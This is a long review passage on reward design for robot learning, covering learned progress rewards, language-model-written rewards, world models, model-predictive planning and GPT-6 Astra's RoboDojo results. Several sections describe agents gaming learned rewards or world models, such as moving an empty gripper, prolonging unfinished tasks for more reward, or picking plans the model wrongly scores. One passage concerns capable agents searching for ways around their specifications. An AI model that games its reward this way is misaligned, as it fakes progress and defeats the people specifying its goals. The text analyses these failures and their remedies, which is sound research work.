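GORDON's higher average, 74.4% against RoboLongR's 31.8%, doesn't establish that it is the better method. Both papers include putting an item in a drawer, where GORDON succeeded 95.0% of the time and RoboLongR 49.3%. But Protopapa and colleagues rebuilt the task for GORDON in a different simulator, used exact object boxes for the reward, and had a planner handle the hand-offs that cause so much trouble in BEHAVIOR-1K. RoboLongR used camera images and a single policy for the whole task.

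STDR and RoboLongR both begin by using elapsed time as a measure of progress. If a person drops a cup halfway through a demonstration and picks it up again, this measure still rises during the drop. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having people label short stretches of a recording as progress, regress or standstill. A network learns to label the rest and adds up the labels to produce a progress curve.

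They use the curve to decide which recorded actions to copy, giving the most weight to actions that led to unusually large gains and little or none to those that led to setbacks. In 99.4% of trials, a two-armed robot trained this way pulled a towel from a pile, folded it and put it in a box. That is the highest success rate of any of these methods on a long task, but training required 20 hours of recordings of one chore.

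| Method | Recordings of the task itself | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STDR | 30 videos | A vision-language model to mark stages; a success signal |
| RoboLongR | 20 demonstrations with robot commands | 1,760 demonstrations of 88 other tasks; 4,000 real-robot recordings; a success signal |
| GORDON | 25 videos without commands | The position and type of every object; a motion planner |
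| ARM | 972 recordings with commands | Human labels of progress and regress |

### How agents exploit a learned reward

A learned reward is reliable only near its training data. The recordings used to train it mostly show competent behaviour, but an agent that starts from scratch spends its early training in situations that no recording contains. The agent then learns to seek whatever the reward network scores highly, including situations that the network scores highly by mistake.

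When Yang and colleagues removed a check that the gripper held the object, STDR moved on to the next stage too early. The agents often moved an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. A change of colour can also break a pixel-based reward. When Protopapa and colleagues recoloured the scene, one such reward scored successful attempts lower than failed ones. GORDON's reward didn't change, because it depends on the types and positions of objects.

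One remedy is to detect unfamiliar situations and give little reward for them. STDR does this with two detectors. The first is a network that compresses and reconstructs recent frames, with a larger error when they are unlike its training data. If the error is too large, STDR resets the stage to 0. The second measures how far an image's features are from those in the demonstrations. As the distance grows, STDR relies less on the progress network and more on the most similar demonstrated frames, and beyond a limit it sets progress to zero.

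This caution can also work against a good method that nobody has demonstrated, because that method may look unfamiliar too. The robot would then earn little reward until it completed the task, which would bring back the exploration problem. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the detectors' contribution.

The detectors can't catch an exploit that looks familiar, such as the empty drawer. RoboLongR therefore checks the learned score against the true outcome and flags any failed attempt whose score ever rose above 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, it adjusts the reward network to give lower scores throughout all three. Without this correction, average success fell from 31.8% to 28.4%.

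The correction is crude, because a failure doesn't show which step went wrong and the robot also loses reward for opening the drawer properly. A single unflagged attempt resets the count, so an agent that exploits the reward only occasionally may go uncorrected for a long time.

RoboLongR also has a flaw that better recognition would not fix. The robot receives its progress score at every step, and the episode ends on success with no bonus. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays at a score of 0.9 for 100 more steps receives a discounted reward of about 57, while one that finishes at once receives at most 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can favour prolonging an unfinished task. Rewarding changes in the score, as potential-based shaping does, would remove this incentive.

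### Letting a language model write the formula

Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write the reward as computer code. The model receives a description of the task and the code that defines the simulated environment, and writes several candidate rewards. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate, measures how well the policy does the real task, and returns the results to the model, along with a record of how each reward term changed during training. The model then revises the best candidate.

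This method automates the trial and error that most engineers use to design rewards, and it could repeat a mistake that Booth and colleagues noted, which is tuning a reward to one learning algorithm. It needs no demonstrations, but it needs the simulator's privileged state to compute the reward and a measure of true success to choose between candidate rewards.

O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and collaborators in which language-model coding agents set up the simulation as well as the reward. If a robot arm fails to drop a syringe into a disposal box, an agent can change the box's shape or rewrite the reward. O'Shei objects that the robot then learns to suit the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction and sensor noise of a real machine. Also, if one model writes both the reward and the test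 of success, a misunderstanding of the task would appear in both, and the scores would not reveal it.

RoboHorizon, which uses a language model to split an instruction into stages and write rewards for them, averaged 39.1% success on the four long tasks, compared with 74.4% for GORDON. The comparison is rough because Protopapa and colleagues took RoboHorizon's figure from its own paper, which used a different simulator and learning algorithm.

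As with STDR, the first three premises remain. A program now writes the reward that the fourth premise calls for, but a person still has to tell it what matters. If the request mentions only cups and a bin, the reward may not penalise splashing coffee on the floor.

### Will robot learning follow language models?

In November 2026, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicted how these methods will fit together. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues roughly as follows:

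1. Language models first became capable by imitating huge amounts of text, then by imitating carefully chosen examples.
2. Imitation left them unreliable. They guessed confidently when they didn't know the answer, and then treated their own mistakes as evidence.
3. RL largely fixed this, because it scores whole attempts by their outcome, and a model that can't recover from an error scores badly.
4. Robot learning is still in the imitation phase and has the same reliability problem. People can't keep correcting robots by hand for every new task.
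5. Robots therefore need RL too, and the winning approach will be to copy real situations into a conventional physics simulator, train there, and return to the real robot.

The predicted order, imitation first and RL second, has some support. π\*0.6 and RoboLongR both work this way, while HIL-SERL skips the imitation phase and uses its demonstrations within RL from the start. But the comparison with language models holds only if imitation makes success common enough for outcome rewards to work, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 20 demonstrations per task were not enough. Robots may need much more imitation before they reach that point. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, says robot data is expensive and that robots do not yet benefit from scale as language models do. Vedder similarly says that robotics has no equivalent of the internet to learn from.

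His fifth step is less secure, because a simulated robot practises in an approximation of the world, whereas a language model practising mathematics works with the same kind of text it will produce in use. Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* define the resulting gap as the same command in the same situation leading to one outcome in the simulator and another in reality.

How much the gap between simulation and reality matters depends on the task. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the result without changes, but that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Contact with objects is particularly difficult to transfer. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical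 compliance*, tested a policy trained on deliberately varied simulations. When the real table was 6 mm too high, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in only 36.7% of trials, and 53.3% ended in a safety stop. A more flexible gripper raised the lift rate to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%, with no change to the training. So a simulation can still be useful when its contacts are slightly wrong, but the hardware may have to compensate for the error.

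The other constraint is the supply of tasks. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated worlds. The cup robot could then practise in a thousand kitchens, but it wouldn't learn to load a dishwasher. Each new task needs its own objects, physics and test of success. Lorica's *I changed my mind about world models* (2026) notes that it takes a lot of labour to build a simulation that captures whatever determines success. Coding agents may reduce that labour considerably. BEHAVIOR-1K shows that people can write success conditions for 1,000 chores, which is much easier than writing 1,000 dense rewards.

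RL on real robots avoids the simulation gap. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that the company's robots improve predictably with more practice time. The company expects the trend to continue to 100% reliability, though this is an extrapolation about its own product. Practice on real robots does not always take prohibitively long. At two minutes each, 1,000 attempts at the cup table would take about 33 hours. A robot that already succeeds one time in five would collect about 200 successes in that time, while one that moved at random would almost certainly have none.

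## Learned world models and the goals they still need

A robot can practise in a simulator, but engineers have to build one for each task. A *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to act as a simulator. It predicts what will follow from the current situation and a possible action. During training, it predicts the next moment of a recording, and a program adjusts the network's weights to bring the prediction closer to what the camera recorded.

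The network learns even when every reward is zero, as with the prediction tasks that help agents learn from images. A failed run by the cup robot still contains 1,200 examples of what an action did to the scene. Yann LeCun (2022), a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, estimated in a lecture that predicting video frames supplies millions of bits per sample, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits for predicting labels that people provide. A yes-or-no reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. A network that can predict how a cup rolls has learned something useful for other tasks with cups, although most of the bits in a video describe details the robot doesn't need, such as shadows and the grain of the table.

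An agent can train a policy by practising inside the model, or it can search the model for a good plan each time it has to act. In both cases it also needs a way to judge the predicted outcomes, because a prediction that the cup will land in the bin doesn't include whether that is good.

### Practising in imagination

Dreamer is the best-known family of agents that practise inside a world model. Its third version, DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trains a world model, a policy and a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. Training repeats these steps:

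1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it saw, did and earned.
2. The world model compresses each image into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also has to rebuild the image from the code, so the code has to keep the details of the scene.
3. Starting from stored situations, the policy and the world model generate imagined runs of about 16 steps.
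4. The critic and the policy learn from these imagined runs, much as they would from real ones.

In its simplest form, the return of an imagined run is

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{15} \gamma^i\, \hat r_{t+i} + \gamma^{16}\, \hat v_{t+16}$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat v$ is the critic's estimate of everything that comes after the run ends. (DreamerV3 averages this with versions that rely on the critic sooner.)

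In tests on 14 varied tasks, performance depended mainly on training the codes to rebuild the images, and much less on training them to predict rewards and values. This weakens the third premise of the argument for shaping, because the vision network no longer has to learn from rare rewards.

A world model lets an agent learn more from the rewards it has found, but the agent still has to find them. The reward predictor can learn only from rewards the agent has received, so if no real run has ever put six cups in the bin, the imagined runs won't contain a meaningful reward for doing so either. DreamerV3 did far better than PPO on the Atari games as a whole, but on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, it scored 1,852 points after 200 million frames, against 2,368 for PPO.

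### What the diamond agents earned rewards for

DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. To find one, a player has to cut wood, craft a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while agents trained with three other algorithms found none.

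The paper accurately describes the rewards as sparse, but the agent was also rewarded for items other than diamonds. In each episode, it received 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also gained or lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it gained or lost. If the task is to find a diamond, the rewards for the first 11 items are shaping rewards, and together they come close to a recipe for getting one. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues took the list from an earlier competition.

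The agent probably couldn't have succeeded without these rewards. Its discount factor was 0.997, so at the start, a reward 24,000 steps away was worth only about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ of its full value. The agent also received a count of every item it carried and a record of the milestones it had reached, and it could craft an item with a single command. Even with this help, by the end of training it found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

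Dreamer 4, from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, never plays the game while learning. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, sees only the screen, and uses an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The world model first learns to predict the videos. The agent then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log. Finally, it practises in imagination. The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes:

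| Item obtained | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from a vision-language model | Imitation, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, with practice in imagination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice in imagination barely changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe, but it raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by more than two-thirds. The agent found only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, though the other agents found none.

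People supplied the goals here too. Event logs in the recordings provided a yes-or-no reward for each of the 20 tasks. During the test, the program also gave the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions, from ten logs and 20 planks to diamonds, so the agent never had to work out that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

A version of the model was trained with the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. On one measure of how well its predictions followed new actions, it achieved 85% of the improvement that came from having all the actions, and on another it achieved 100%. This is encouraging for robotics, where videos are plentiful but few come with a record of the robot's commands.

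### Searching for a plan at every step

An agent can also use a world model without training a policy. In *model-predictive control* (MPC), a program predicts the results of many possible action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, looks at the new camera image and searches again. To decide which sequence is best, it needs a score. One option is to add up predicted rewards over the next $h$ steps:

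$$a^*_{1:h} = \arg\max_{a_{1:h}} \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{h} \gamma^{i-1}\, \hat r_i + \gamma^{h}\, \hat v_h \Big)$$

TD-MPC2, an algorithm that Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, works this way, so someone has to supply a reward for each task. The alternative is to compare the predicted outcome with a picture of the goal:

$$a^*_{1:h} = \arg\min_{a_{1:h}} \lVert P(a_{1:h};\, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the code for the current image, $P(a_{1:h}; z)$ is the predicted code after $h$ actions, and $z_g$ is the code for the goal image. The double bars denote the sum of the differences between the predicted code and the goal code. This distance serves as a dense reward, which a person specifies by supplying a photograph of the goal instead of writing a formula.

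*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes an early system of this kind, DINO-WM, which trains a small predictor on top of DINOv2, an existing image network. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) presented in *V-JEPA 2*, builds on a network that had learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. They used no rewards, and no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded. To choose an action, the program does the following:

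1. It draws 800 random candidates.
2. It predicts the code that would follow each one and measures its distance from the goal code.
3. It keeps the best candidates and draws 800 new ones from the region around them.
4. After ten rounds, it carries out the average of the best candidates.

This search took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, the same kind of search took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates.

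The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a VLA that imitates demonstrations and can also take a picture as its goal.

| Task | Goal images | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the gripper to a point | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 15% | 65% |
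| Grasp a box | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| Carry a cup | 1 | 15% | 75% |
| Carry a box | 1 | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 3 | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 3 | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for a robot that had no practice in either laboratory and no reward. But the last two tasks used three photographs: one of the gripper holding the object, one of the object near its destination, and one of it in place. The program pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. In at least one of the laboratories, the search looked only one action ahead, and an action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. So whoever took the photographs and set the timetable did most of the long-range planning. Such *subgoals* serve much the same purpose as rewards for intermediate steps, although a photograph is easier to produce than a reward formula.

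### From one photograph to a plan

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC with only the final image, without the two extra photographs, and it failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. The robot has to reach for the object before it can carry it, which may take the gripper further from its position in the goal image. A search that looks only a short way ahead rejects such moves. Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm had a similar problem, because it had to give up one reward before earning a larger one.

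To address this, the researchers added a second world model that predicts in longer jumps. It trains on three moments taken from up to four seconds of video. A network compresses all the actions between one moment and the next into four numbers, called a macro-action, and the model learns to predict the later moment from the earlier one and the macro-action. When the robot acts, the program first searches for a few macro-actions that lead to the goal image. The predicted result of the first macro-action becomes the subgoal for the ordinary search.

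With this addition, the robot placed the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%, still from a single goal image. Its success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. A version of the VLA π0.5, which took instructions in words and was trained on about 77 times as much data, placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%.

This is good evidence that a model can find its own subgoals in short tasks, so a person has to specify only the end. Longer tasks remain harder. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the researchers compared DINO-WM with and without the second model:

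| Distance to the goal | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with long jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| 75 steps | 17% | 61% |

*PILOT* (2026) gets its subgoals from a video-generation model and uses an imitation policy to suggest where to search. Both are large pretrained models adapted with a few demonstrations, so people still have to show the robot how to do the task.

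Another weakness is that codes can be easy to predict and still leave out what matters, such as the angle of the gripper. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two training tasks. In the first, the network predicts which action led from one code to the next. In the second, its codes have to match the physical positions and movements in the scene. The planner succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T and 87% on a simulated cube task. The second training task improved results on all four benchmarks, but it requires physical measurements in the training data, which internet videos don't have.

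### Errors that grow and errors that a planner finds

When a world model predicts many steps ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors build up. Suppose a model misplaces a cup by 1 millimetre at every step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, perhaps because the gripper meets the misplaced cup at the wrong angle. After $h$ steps, the error in millimetres is

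$$\frac{1.1^h - 1}{0.1}$$

This gives 1 millimetre after one step, 36 millimetres after 16 steps and about 1.2 metres after 50 steps, which the cup robot takes in five seconds.

Searching again after every action helps because each new camera image corrects the starting point. *PILOT* therefore distinguishes the length of the task from the length of the prediction. A robot can complete a long task through many short searches, provided that each search has guidance about which direction to take. Predicting further ahead in a single step also helps. In the hierarchical planning experiments, the ordinary model needed up to 16 predictions to look two seconds ahead, while the second model needed one. The second model was less accurate than the ordinary model up to about one second ahead, but more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds.

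The other problem gets worse as the planner searches more. Suppose it draws random plans for getting a cup into a bin. One plan in a hundred is good and works 90% of the time. The rest work 5% of the time, but for two plans in a hundred the model wrongly predicts 99% success, perhaps because it lets the cup pass through the side of the bin. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, so the more plans it draws, the more likely it is to pick one that the model is wrong about.

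| Plans considered | Actual success rate | Success rate with a perfect model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12% | 13% |
| 35 | 18% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 90% |

When the planner compares 1,000 plans, it will almost certainly choose one that the model wrongly scores above every good plan. The model would still look very accurate in a test on randomly chosen plans, because it is wrong about only 2% of them. A policy trained on the model's predictions can exploit its errors in the same way, just as agents exploit learned rewards.

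When people started building in Oasis, an earlier world model of Minecraft, they placed a few blocks and the model filled in large structures that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building a wall there could easily exploit this error by placing a few blocks and waiting. In Dreamer 4's model, a person could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis. Its memory still covers less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

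These systems include precautions against agents exploiting the world model's mistakes. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy during training for departing too far from what human players do. It also trains its world model on ordinary stretches of play rather than a selection of successful ones, so that the model doesn't predict success too often. Assran and colleagues limit the size of each movement because their model saw few large ones in training. None of the experiments measures how often agents exploit the model's mistakes, so it is hard to tell how well these precautions work.

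### Reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator

Short predictions create a difficulty for sparse rewards. If a model is reliable for only a few seconds, an imagined run almost never reaches the end of a two-minute task, so a reward for finishing would nearly always be zero. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *RISE*, where they train a real two-armed robot inside a learned simulator. Their system works as follows:

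1. The robot's policy, a version of π0.5, learns from demonstrations, its own successes and failures, and human corrections.
2. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy proposes a short series of movements.
3. A video model predicts what the robot's cameras would show.
4. A second network, $V$, estimates how much progress towards finishing the task each predicted image shows.
5. The policy trains on the movements together with their advantage, as π\*0.6 does.

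The advantage is the average predicted progress over the next $H$ images, minus the current progress:

$$A = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

If the robot is at 0.40 and the next three predicted images show 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46, the advantage is 0.04. The program predicts at most two such series in a row, because errors would otherwise build up.

| Training method | Sort bricks from a moving belt | Pack a backpack | Close a box |
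| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Further training with PPO | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

These are large gains on real tasks, and the robot didn't need more physical practice during the imagined stage. But RISE depends on a dense learned reward. Like STDR, the progress network first learned to predict how much of a demonstration's time had passed. It then learned from successes and failures. In separate tests on the bricks, the full system succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% without the training on elapsed time and 35% without the training on outcomes.

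The robot also needed real data throughout training. Its success rate at sorting bricks was 5% when recorded data made up 10% of the training mix, and 50% when it made up 60%. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the policy forgetting what it had learned. The results might look much the same if the policy had begun to exploit mistakes in the simulator, which they acknowledge can produce physically impossible events in rare situations.

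The method replaces practice on a robot with computing time. Training the video model took about seven days on 16 high-end graphics cards, and adapting it to the tasks took another three days on eight cards. *Ep#101* (Paxton, 2026) presents another approach, developed by Joseph Amigo, Rooholla Khorrambahkt and colleagues. A large world model predicts what will happen, while a small one calculates how changing the actions would change the result. On a real version of Push-T, this approach needed much less experience than PPO.

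### LeCun's case for prediction and planning

LeCun wants to go much further and make prediction and planning the basis of intelligent machines. His argument in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and related talks runs roughly as follows:

1. People and animals learn new tasks with far less practice than today's machines.
2. Trial and error in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so a machine should learn mostly by watching.
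3. Watching also provides far more information than rewards do.
4. A machine that can predict the results of its actions can compare plans in advance, instead of having to try them.
5. Its behaviour should therefore come from planning to keep a built-in cost low, with little need for external rewards.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a proposed machine with six modules. One perceives the situation, one predicts, one computes the cost, one searches for actions, one serves as short-term memory, and a *configurator* adjusts the others for each task. The cost module consists of a fixed *intrinsic cost*, which measures something like discomfort, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost.

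The robot experiments support the second and fourth steps. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to handle cups from video and 62 hours of robot data, without attempting any task for a reward. It is less clear whether planning can replace most trial and error. The highest success rates on long real tasks in this line of work come from RISE, which still learns by trial and error, though much of it happens in imagination. Even Dreamer 4 needed practice in imagination to improve on what it had learned by watching. In every case, people supplied milestones, instructions, photographs or progress estimates.

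### Who writes the cost?

Steven Byrnes, who also argues that reward design needs its own field, objects to the fifth step. LeCun has suggested that machines of this kind could be controllable, and even kind and empathetic. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) replies that this may be possible, but only if someone solves the hard and still unsolved technical problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost. He loosely compares the role of the intrinsic cost to that of innate human drives such as avoiding pain.

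This is hard because the program has to compute the cost from the world model's learned codes, which have no labels such as "cup" or "person in distress". For the cup table, a photograph solves the problem, because the program can measure the distance between codes without labels. But no photograph shows a robot being honest or considerate. Engineers could train a network to recognise these qualities, but a planner could exploit it like any other learned reward.

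A strong reply from LeCun's side is that a shaped reward has to define the task and also make it learnable, and many of the failures of shaping come from combining these two jobs. If the world model handles learning, the cost only has to define the task. The cost is also separate from the rest of the system, so engineers can change it without retraining. V-JEPA 2-AC used the same weights to reach, grasp and carry, and only the goal photographs changed. If a robot spills coffee, its designers can add a cost for tilting a full cup, and the next plan will account for it. They can also inspect the robot's predictions before it moves. LeCun compares safety to the engineering of cars and jet engines, which became reliable through continuous refinement, without anyone first solving "the safety problem". Every other approach to AI also needs someone to specify goals, so Byrnes's objection isn't a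 reason to prefer one of those.

This reply is mostly convincing for household robots, as long as their mistakes are easy to see and correct. Adjusting a cost function is easier than retraining a policy with a new reward. However, the two jobs are not yet fully separate, since current systems still need subgoals or progress estimates for longer tasks. The reply is weaker for the agents that concern Byrnes, which, unlike jet engines, might search for ways around their specifications and be capable enough to cause serious harm before anyone could correct the cost function. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet the objection, but neither side has tested such an agent.

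Even on the cup table, choosing the goal takes some care. If the photograph shows six cups in the bin and a clean floor, spilling coffee will take the robot further from the goal, whereas a reward for cups alone would not penalize the spill. But if someone has moved a chair since the photograph was taken, the robot will also count the chair's new position as an error.

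## Planning over skills, from motion planners to language models

A planner can ignore a moved chair if its goal is a short list of facts that must be true at the end, such as "cup 3 is in the bin", instead of a photograph. Engineers programmed robots to plan this way decades before deep RL. The modern version is *task and motion planning*, which combines a search over symbolic actions with a search for movements the robot can physically make. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field.

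### Clearing the table by search

For each skill, the planner needs a list of *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold before the robot can use the skill, and *effects*, which are the facts the skill changes.

| Skill | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a cup | The gripper is empty and the cup is on the table | The gripper holds the cup |
| Put the cup in the bin | The gripper holds the cup | The cup is in the bin and the gripper is empty |
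| Put the cup on the table | The gripper holds the cup | The cup is on the table and the gripper is empty |

At the start, all six cups are on the table and the gripper is empty. The search runs as follows:

1. The only skill whose preconditions hold is picking up a cup. The planner assumes that the robot picks up cup 1 and updates its list of facts.
2. The robot could now put the cup in the bin or back on the table. Putting it back leads to a situation the planner has already considered, so it drops that option.
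3. With cup 1 in the bin, the planner continues with cup 2, and so on. After 12 actions, all six cups are in the bin.

This search takes a computer almost no time, because the problem has only 256 states: 64 with an empty gripper and 192 with a cup in it.

To carry out "pick up cup 4", the program also has to find a grasp, joint angles that bring the gripper there, and a path that hits nothing. Suppose cup 2 stands so close in front of cup 4 that every grasp of cup 4 would knock cup 2 over. The motion planner finds no path, the program records that cup 2 is in the way, and the search finds a new sequence that moves cup 2 first. Some planners, like this one, choose the sequence before they look for movements. Others collect possible grasps and paths first, or alternate between the two.

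Planning over skills makes the horizon much shorter. Five minutes of control at 20 commands a second takes 6,000 decisions, while this plan has 12. The planner also doesn't have to find the goal by chance, because the effects specify what each action achieves.

With 20 cups there would be about 11.5 million states, so larger problems need a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. The number of cups outside the bin can be used for this, as it was for shaping, but a planner can also derive a heuristic automatically from the preconditions and effects.

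### What someone has to supply

No part of this method uses a reward, but someone has to supply the skills, the symbols and the goal.

Planning over skills requires skills that work. In BEHAVIOR-1K, agents that chose among ready-made skills failed every chore once grasping became fully physical. The planner's symbols also have to match the world, so a program must decide from camera images whether, for example, a cup is in the bin. If the cup has slipped out of the gripper and the program misses it, the rest of the plan relies on a false fact.

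The goal can be wrong in the same way as a task reward. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on robots, examines the written goal for cooking bacon in BEHAVIOR-1K. The goal doesn't require turning off the stove. It also counts bacon as cooked once its temperature passes a threshold, even if the bacon is burnt. In another benchmark, the instruction is to put three condiments in a box, but the success check also requires two of the bottles to stand upright.

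Researchers have tried to learn the symbols instead of writing them by hand. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) starts from a set of skills, which someone still has to provide. The robot tries each skill and learns in which situations it works and what situations it leads to. It needs symbols only for these situations, because a plan is sound if each skill ends in a situation where the next one works.

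Asai and Fukunaga (2018) learned symbols directly from images in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*. They trained a network to compress each image into a string of bits, using pairs of images from before and after an action. An ordinary planner then searched over the bits and solved puzzles such as sliding tiles. But the bits have no names, so the user can't use them to write a goal such as "all cups are in the bin". The user has to supply a picture instead, as with planning inside a learned world model.

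### Language models choose the next skill

A language model already connects the words "used cup" and "bin", so engineers don't have to write down every such fact. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues introduced in 2022, used this knowledge to choose among a fixed list of skills. For each skill $k$, it multiplied two numbers:

$$\text{score}(k) = p_{\text{language}}(k \mid \text{request, steps so far}) \times p_{\text{success}}(k \mid \text{camera image})$$

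The language model supplies the first number, which measures how well the skill's description fits as the next step. The second is the estimated chance that the robot can carry out the skill from its current state. If "wipe the table" gets 0.5 from the language model but the robot has no sponge in reach and an estimated 10% chance of success, the product is 0.05. If "pick up the cup" gets 0.3 and has an 80% chance, the product is 0.24. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list of steps, and repeats the process.

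SayCan's success estimates came from RL with a reward for completing each skill, so a new chore needed no reward of its own.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems that followed. In Code as Policies, the language model wrote short programs that called control functions. In VoxPoser, it built maps of where the gripper should and shouldn't go, and a motion planner planned the arm's path from them. As before, the language model decided what to do and other software moved the arm. In an early exception, GPT-4 wrote the gripper's whole path, but it relied on separate networks to find the objects. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that frontier models with direct control still completed at most 5.5% of the tasks in a standard tabletop benchmark.

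### GPT-6 Astra controls the arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. They gave it no ready-made skills and no further training. At each turn, Astra received three camera images, the positions of the arms, and a description of the task and its scoring stages. It returned a target position for one or both grippers, and ordinary software computed the joint movements.

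Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 public robot policies on the leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 10.95% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.08% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

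Astra's lead comes entirely from tasks where the main difficulty is understanding the request. It arranged blocks to form the largest number in 60% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy. It built a tower in 2%, compared with 78.7%, and never inserted tubes into a rack. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers didn't rerun the trained policies with the task descriptions that Astra received.

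Astra could also correct itself. The researchers reversed the coordinate axes on eight pickup tasks that it normally solved, without explaining the change, and it still succeeded on four. In one of these attempts, it wrote that it had estimated forward and back the wrong way round.

### How much depends on the software around the model

The first RoboDojo scores understated what Astra could do. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, changed the software that connects the model to the robot:

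- The original software discarded all but the last two sets of images. Theirs kept the whole episode.
- It stopped every movement after at most 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again.
- It added estimates of depth and let the model run code to calculate positions.

On a smaller set of 111 attempts, the score with partial credit rose from 29.7 to 50.3. The precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1, slightly above DM0.5's 24.8 on the full test. Each attempt cost at least $12.53.

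More time helps as well. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 81.9% success on RoboDojo when Astra first studied the training demonstrations and then had up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate. Attempts under these conditions averaged more than three hours.

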